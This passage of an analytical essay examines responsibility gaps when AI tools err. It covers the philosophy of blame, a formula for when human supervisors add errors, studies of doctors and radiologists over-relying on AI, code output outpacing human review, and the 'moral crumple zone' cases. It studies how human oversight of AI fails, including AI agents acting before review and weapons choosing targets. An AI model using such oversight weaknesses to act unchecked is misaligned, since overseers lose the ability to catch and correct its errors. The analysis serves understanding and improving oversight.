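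Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society bears the loss. Matthias claims that with learning machines, such cases will become common in everyday life, where the people who bear the loss haven't agreed to the risk.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. In the central example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

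- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as with artillery shells that may land in the wrong place. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
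- The machine can't be responsible unless people could punish it, and that would require it to suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He argues that it is wrong to use these weapons because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

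That conclusion partly undermines the argument for it. If using the weapons is wrong for this reason, and an army knows the reason and uses them anyway, we can blame the people who decided to use them. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for recklessness, and that the families of the dead soldiers want someone to answer for the killing itself. The reply has some force, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than "no one is responsible" suggests.

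### Four gaps instead of one

Using a single word for the problem hides the fact that different things can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four of them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The examples from the X-ray case are not from their paper.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | No reasonable test would have found the defect |
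| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The doctor can't tell the patient why the tool marked nothing |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital group can't find out how the maker chose the threshold |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The maker's engineers believe that safety is the hospital's job |

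Learning machines are only part of the cause of these gaps. The problem of many hands produced culpability gaps in large bureaucracies long before AI. Public accountability often fails for commercial reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors in the United States who could not or would not explain why systems that decided on welfare benefits had failed. A fracture tool with completely fixed rules could therefore leave all four gaps.

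The active responsibility gap seems the most useful addition, because it exists before anyone gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who believes that a product benefits the public and that limiting its bad effects is somebody else's job. They also describe soldiers who know they must use a weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the ability to resist pressure from above. Telling people about their duties might help the manager but would do little for the soldiers.

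Culpability gaps matter partly because designers and operators who can usually avoid blame with a good excuse have less reason to be careful. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation, and people who want someone to blame may settle for a scapegoat.

### Those who deny or welcome the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the problem exists. As John Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a person. If we can't, and machines are not fit subjects for blame, then nobody deserves blame, so the demand to blame someone is a mistake and there is still no gap.

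This argument works well against the culpability gap. An earthquake, for example, leaves no such gap, even though its victims may be furious. The argument works less well against the other three gaps, because people can owe an explanation without being at fault. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demanding answers as one way people find out who is responsible, so it makes sense to demand them before knowing who is at fault, if anyone is.

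Tigard proposes remedies, including action against designers, programmers or users and changes to how people deal with the technology in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that debugging a neural network, though a sensible response to its malfunction, doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This is probably the best way to think about expected errors. If a tool is expected to miss 10 cases in 100, it is usually pointless to ask who is to blame for any one miss, but reasonable to ask whether someone should have sold, bought or approved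 the tool.

But it can be difficult to say what level is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but call the proposal close to question-begging. Engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it involves for AI.

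Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes the middle position that autonomous systems may create responsibility gaps, but that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it should trouble us. This part of the dispute seems mostly about wording. If Champagne is right about the word, Königs could use a different one and still ask what anybody loses when nobody is to blame for a harm. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, arguing that the concept is defective and that philosophers should divide it in two.

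A different reply is that people rarely have full knowledge and control even without machines. *Find the Gap* (2024) points out that if a shortage of either removed responsibility, responsibility between people would make no sense. Surgeons operate without knowing exactly how a patient will react, and we still sometimes blame them. This is a good objection to Matthias, who moves quickly from reduced control to no responsibility. But it doesn't establish how much knowledge and control is enough, so it doesn't settle whether the doctor with twenty seconds per image has enough of them to be blamed.

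Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, suggests that we learn more about doctors than about AI from discussing gaps in medicine, because the discussion brings out obligations doctors had before the technology arrived. Große (2026), in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, responds with an example from medical training. A cardiologist remarked that Große might be among the last generations of students to learn properly how to listen to a heart with a stethoscope, because AI would increasingly take over. If doctors have a professional duty to stay competent, a hospital that lets them lose a skill makes that duty harder to fulfil. A later doctor who lacks the skill to spot the AI's mistake may have an excuse that the people who stopped teaching it do not.

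Danaher, unusually, sees some value in the responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, as when two patients will die without intensive care and there is only one bed. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, delegate it to others, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. All three have drawbacks, but Danaher argues that autonomous machines could reduce those of delegation, provided that we accept some responsibility gaps as a good thing.

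Even if this holds for intensive care, it hardly applies to the missed fracture, because nobody had a reason to leave the bone untreated. It fits the maker's choice of threshold better, since a lower threshold spares some patients a missed fracture but gives others a needless scan. But someone would still have to decide to leave that choice to a machine, and that person could be asked to explain the decision.

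*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) instead proposes that people in medicine volunteer to share the responsibility that a gap leaves unassigned, and Kiener (2022) asks whether people can bridge gaps at will. Volunteering can probably create some kinds of responsibility. A hospital that promises to explain and pay for every missed fracture, for example, has a duty to do so. But nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering, because a promise made today doesn't change what the person knew or could have done last week.

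### When a doctor may rely on the tool

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, discuss almost the same situation as the X-ray case, in which an imaging system fails to indicate cancer and the doctor who relies on it misses the cancer too. They propose judging the doctor by the legal principle of confidence, which allows people who take part in a shared activity to assume that the others are doing their duty. For example, a driver with a green light doesn't have to stop and check that the cross traffic has stopped, and a surgeon doesn't have to repeat the anaesthetist's work.

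The assumption ends when there are clear and concrete signs that something is wrong. A driver who sees a lorry speeding towards the red light has to brake. In the same way, Verdicchio and Perin argue, a doctor may normally trust a certified tool but sometimes has a duty to contradict it. They give two examples of when the doctor can no longer simply trust it:

- The doctor uses the tool for something outside its authorised purpose.
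- The doctor has serious and concrete doubts about its reliability.

A sudden change in the tool's output would also count as a sign of trouble. If it normally marks one wrist in five and has marked none since Monday, the doctor should have somebody check it. Without such a sign, the doctor may rely on the tool by default and doesn't have to prove that doing so was justified. Verdicchio and Perin hope that this will discourage blind acceptance without making doctors check everything twice.

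They also reject the simple idea that responsibility moves from the doctor to the developer as automation increases, because it includes only two parties. In their example of software that looks for malformations in the brain, they count at least six, any of which could cause a missed diagnosis. The scanner or the software that cleans up the image might be faulty. The reference brain used for comparison could hide the malformation, or the researchers might have left the relevant feature out of their model. The classification software might malfunction, or the doctor might wrongly overrule a correct result. With a neural network, the cause could also be badly chosen settings or training data that contained no examples of the disease.

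The proposal handles malfunctions sensibly. It excuses the doctor in the hidden-defect version and directs attention to the people who should have tested the update. It is less helpful with expected errors, because the principle lets people assume that others have done their duty, not that the result is correct. If a maker promises that its tool will find 90 of every 100 fractures, and it does, the maker has kept its promise even though the tool misses 10. If the hospital employs the doctor to catch those 10, the doctor can't rely on the tool to have caught them.

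Verdicchio and Perin also acknowledge that a doctor may only notice signs of error by examining the tool's conclusion, which is the work that reliance was meant to save. They consider reliance imprudent when a system is so opaque that its users can't follow how it reached a result, and suggest that the doctor should then make an independent diagnosis, whether or not anything looks wrong. Many image-reading tools are neural networks of this kind, so doctors who use them could easily end up having to make their own diagnosis in most cases.

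They hope explanations will allow an "alert confidence", but recognise that a highlighted area can draw the doctor's attention away from the real problem. Cabitza's experiments give some reason to take that risk seriously. A record of how often the tool has been right at this hospital might justify relying on it better than an explanation would, because the record is evidence of the tool's results and nobody has to understand how the tool works to use it.

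### Whether a supervisor closes the gap or hides it

Suppose a hospital lets the fracture tool work alone and then, after complaints that nobody is responsible, has a doctor sign every report. The hospital will probably miss fewer fractures if the doctor has time to check the images. If the doctor has no time and just follows the tool, the hospital will miss as many as before, but a doctor will have signed each mistaken report.

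In the second case, patients are no better off. The hospital can now name somebody after each miss, but that person doesn't meet the conditions for blame. Any earlier culpability gap remains and is now harder to see. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes this risk for people who supervise drone swarms in disasters, who may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree.

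In a footnote, Matthias considered having an expert check each diagnosis made by a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Matthias called this the "trivial solution", but it is impossible in those places, and Matthias added that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. That last claim was too pessimistic, because even a hospital with plenty of experts can gain from a tool that makes different mistakes than they do. But Matthias was right that a person can't effectively supervise a machine that has much better information or acts too fast.

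Sparrow accepts that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon it as combat speeds up. Approval may also be worth less than it seems. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to turn radar data into icons for friend and foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire. But if an icon is wrong and there is no time to check it, the pilot is in much the same position as the doctor whose screen shows a cropped image.

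Adding a supervisor affects the other gaps differently. A doctor can tell the patient what they saw and why they signed, which is an improvement on a machine that can't answer for anything, but the doctor still can't explain why the tool marked nothing. The active responsibility gap may even widen, because engineers who know that a doctor checks every image have less reason to worry about rare mistakes, and the doctor may check less carefully because the engineers and the regulator have tested the tool.

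A hospital can find out beforehand which kind of supervisor it has by trying to list, for each error the tool is likely to make, what the doctor would notice, how much time there would be, and what the doctor could do. For a fracture that the tool misses but a person can see, the answers might be a thin line on the bone, five minutes, and a second reading. With the cropped images, the doctor would notice nothing. Sending a test image with a known break near the edge through the system every morning would protect patients from that defect far better than requiring another signature.

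## How well people catch AI errors

A hospital can learn from such a list what a doctor could notice, but not how often doctors actually notice it. The argument for blaming the supervisor is based on the assumption that someone who watches a tool continuously can foresee and prevent its errors. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, usually by giving people an AI system that is sometimes wrong and counting how many of its errors they correct. How often people overrule the AI when it is right matters just as much.

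### How a supervisor can add errors

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The supervisor corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *o* of the right outputs. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The first term covers the errors that get past the supervisor, and the second covers the errors that the supervisor adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the supervisor corrects half of its errors. If the supervisor also overturns 3% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 4.88%, so the patients would do better with the tool alone. If the supervisor catches the same errors but overturns only 1% of the correct outputs, the rate falls to 2.96%.

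Supervision lowers the error rate only if *o* is smaller than *ed*/(1 − *e*). For a supervisor who corrects half of the tool's errors, the limits are:

| Tool's error rate | Supervision helps only if the supervisor overturns fewer than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 18 right outputs |
| 4% | 1 in 48 |
| 1% | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 |

Better tools are harder to supervise usefully. The last tool in the table is almost always right, so a supervisor who disagrees with it is usually mistaken. A supervisor who overturned 1% of its correct outputs would add about 20 errors for each one they corrected, and the final error rate would be ten times the tool's own.

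The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the tool's errors are missed fractures and the supervisor's are needless scans, and a missed fracture is ten times as bad, the limit in the last row rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, which is still hard for a tired person to meet.

### The evidence up to 2024

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. One reason he gave the Financial Times is that overseers have to get through many cases on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

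*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

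The averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made things worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research group, which used the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
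| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling an AI that can tell them apart, so they presumably reject too many of its correct answers.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so cases where a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone are probably more common now.

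### Doctors and language models

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

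Later results are better for the doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues found in a 2026 trial that AI helped doctors whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. But doctors using AI still did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

Those trials left the AI's mistakes to chance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that offered 44 doctors ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, while the doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the first group scored more than 20 points lower on those cases on average.

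The doctors didn't have to use ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently didn't fully protect them from its errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the course.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these studies. In it, 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong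 ones.

Doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong advice. When none of the sources seemed to support it, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The gap is wide, though there were only 48 cases.

As a way of helping doctors, CORA was a success. It looks different if the doctors are there to catch CORA's errors. From the published counts, one can work out that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors with CORA did worse than CORA alone. The counts also supply the numbers for the formula:

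- CORA was wrong in 92 decisions (*e* = 12.5%).
- The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (*d* = 34%).
- They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right (*o* = 10%).

If the doctors had caught errors at the same rate, they would have had to bring *o* below 5% to improve on CORA. In most of the 67 cases, a doctor had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it. Exam questions also suit an AI better than clinical work does, since a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask about things that nobody wrote down.

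### Reading images

Radiologists are just as easy to mislead. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

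A smaller study is more like the missed fracture case, because the AI's error was to mark nothing. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. They found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% when working with the AI. With the AI, they therefore caught only about half as many of its misses as a test of their unaided skill would suggest.

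Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would see, and no patient's care depended on the answers. AI looks much better in trials in real clinics. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

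With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44% less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover cancers that appeared between screening rounds. These should become more common if radiologists' vigilance drops harmfully. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the AI made radiologists careless.

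AI has had similar success in colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients when an AI marked possible growths in the bowel during the examination, compared with 40% without it. Pathologists also did well in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

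These trials show that AI can improve a department's performance, but they provide less evidence about whether doctors catch its errors. MASAI had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so nobody knows how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected or how many of its correct warnings they dismissed.

Sánchez offers a plausible reason why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot quickly by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes about as much work as making the diagnosis oneself. By the same reasoning, a tool's false alarms should be much easier to catch than its misses. If the tool marks nothing on an image of a wrist, the doctor has to search the whole image to check it, as they would without the tool.

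### Why errors get through

Attention is part of the explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 argument by Parasuraman and Manzey that over-reliance on automation comes from how people allocate their attention. Attention is limited, and checking a tool that has been right all month seems a poor use of it. Giving the tool less attention is reasonable for each image, so the problem is hard to fix by telling people to concentrate.

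Rare errors are even harder to catch. A doctor who reads 50 images a day with a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 will see about one error per month of work. Experiments rarely use such low error rates because the results would take too long to collect. In Dratsch's experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ones. People would probably do no better at catching an error that comes once a month.

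*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above or below 25%. This happened as often without time pressure as with it, but time pressure seems to have made the final estimates less accurate.

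A supervisor may also make mistakes on the same cases as the tool. In the CORA study, the doctors' first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions in which CORA was wrong, compared with 27% of those in which it was right (again worked out from the published counts). When both CORA and the doctor's first answer were wrong, no doctor ended with the right answer. Multiplying the doctor's error rate by the tool's would therefore give a hospital a much too optimistic estimate of its safety.

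### Do doctors lose their skill?

There is now some direct evidence for and against Cabitza's warning that people who delegate too much lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

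Other things may have changed over those months, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal, and found no other direct evidence. But the review, published in October 2026, doesn't cover a Norwegian trial from June by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often each found a growth of at least 5 mm:

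| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group had lost or gained any skill by the end.

The Norwegian trial is better designed because it followed the same doctors through all three phases according to a plan. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, whereas in Poland they were 31% lower. A fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway. But the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian count leaves out growths under 5 mm. In the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, much of the AI's benefit came from finding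 adenomas of 5 mm or less, so a loss of skill at finding the smallest ones could have gone undetected in Norway.

Training with AI might even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. Six people are too few to settle much. There isn't yet enough evidence to say whether AI generally ruins doctors' skills or leaves them intact over many years.

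### More work than people can review

All these experiments gave people time to look at every case. But AI can produce so much work that supervisors stop looking at some of it, and this has gone furthest in programming.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study had data on 802 developers, and its main figures cover the 564 who had been active for at least three months. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month.

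| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer had twice as much to read and mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors in the code they look at. If the share of changes they look at falls from 89% to 68%, the share of all errors they catch falls from about 45% to 34%, even if they read as carefully as before.

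The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This might mean that the missing reviews weren't catching much, or that the AI reviewers made up for them. But developers undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and later maintenance problems. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slow one.

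Reviewers at the company did not neglect AI-written code in particular. After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, it was as likely to get a human review as other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared in an analysis that weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few very productive people. The problem in both places seems to be volume. (It becomes harder still when AI agents act before anyone could review them.)

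### Remedies that researchers have tested

Studies of whether AI explanations help people catch errors have had mixed results. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither explaining the AI's answers nor telling people how confident it was made a significant difference. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study with 101 radiologists and 20 difficult cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

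Some of that gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all versions of the AI were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They also tried a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to. When the top diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists adopted it 63–80% of the time, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

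Explanations may work better if people also find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that told participants the correct answers. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when participants got both explanations and feedback, but worse when they got explanations without feedback. No study had compared the two conditions directly, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust a tool if they never find out whether it was right, and doctors who send a patient home with a missed fracture often don't find out.

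There is better evidence for a warning aimed at doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a score, which was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, and planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes by itself. Models from different families can also share blind spots, as doctors and CORA did, so they could give a wrong answer a green light, which could be worse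 than showing no light.

Hospitals can also keep the AI's result from the doctor until the doctor has finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than the usual reading by two radiologists. It also can't cause the effect seen in the British readers, because the radiologists don't know when the AI has found nothing and so can't relax in response. However, it saves no reading time, whereas MASAI nearly halved it.

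To handle the large volume of code, He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human. This is sensible, but their study didn't test whether it works. Towards the end, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, but He and colleagues didn't measure the effect on errors separately.

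### When supervision gives real control

A hospital can measure how much control its doctors have over the tool's errors. It could take a hundred old X-rays with fractures that the tool missed, mix them into ordinary work over several months, and count how many the doctors find (with a safeguard so that no false report reaches a patient). The share they find would give *d* to within about 10 percentage points. To estimate *o*, the hospital could ask other doctors to judge a sample of the cases in which someone overruled the tool, without telling them which answer was the tool's.

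If the doctors find 80 of the 100 fractures at their normal pace, they have real control over the tool's misses, and it is fair to expect a good explanation from a doctor who overlooked an obvious fracture. If they find 20, the second premise is false for that hospital, regardless of its oversight policy.

When a hospital compares a doctor who missed something with competent colleagues, the colleagues should see the image with the tool's output on the screen and have no more time than the doctor had. Otherwise the hospital might blame the doctor for missing something that most colleagues would find without the tool but overlook when the tool has marked nothing.

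On this evidence, supervisors have the most control when they can do the task at least as well as the tool, can check an output without redoing all the work, and form their own view independently. Radiologists who read mammograms before seeing the AI's result come close to meeting these conditions, but a doctor weighing a fluent diagnosis from a model that is usually right does not.

For very accurate tools, it may be better to ask the supervisor to do less. Suppose again that a tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A doctor who reconsiders every case, corrects half the errors and overturns 1% of the right answers raises the error rate from 0.1% to about 1.05%. Another doctor overrules the tool only when there is a clear sign of trouble, such as the wrong patient's name or an image with part of the wrist cut off. If that doctor corrects only a fifth of the errors but overturns just 1 in 10,000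 right answers, the rate falls to 0.09%. The improvement is small. The doctor has no control over the other four-fifths of the errors, so preventing them is up to the people who build, test and buy the tool.

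## Why blame falls on the person nearest the machine

A supervisor may get the blame for a tool's errors despite having limited control over them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a largely automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, so the failure looks like human error rather than a fault in the technology.

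Elish's main examples are a nuclear accident, a plane crash and a death caused by a self-driving test car.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of its cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a valve opened to release pressure. The valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because somebody had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed.

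The operators made things much worse by shutting off the remaining emergency pumps. They thought there was too much water, because they had no direct gauge of the cooling water and judged its level by another tank, which stayed full. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers mostly blamed the operators. A presidential commission found wider problems, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error. But the people who designed the control room without the right gauge also made errors, as did the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe.

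### Air France 447

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without them, so it switched off and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. The crew had enough height and time to recover by pointing the nose down, but they never managed it, and all 228 people on board died.

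The cockpit's design made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. Their controls were not linked, so one could push forward while the other pulled back without either noticing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

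American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Readers learned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish's best argument is about certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on flight 447 did not malfunction, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could have failed. Certification did not cover the handover itself, even though people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

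### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds:

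| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car keeps reclassifying her, and each time discards the record of her movements |
| 1.2 | The car detects an emergency, holds off braking for one second and gives no alert |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
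| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and relied on the operator in a real emergency. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have interfered with Uber's radar, and had not fully replaced it. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

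According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The causes in the first column of the next table come from the investigators' summary, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

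| Cause, according to the NTSB | What followed |
|---|---|
| Probable cause: the operator did not monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' supervised probation |
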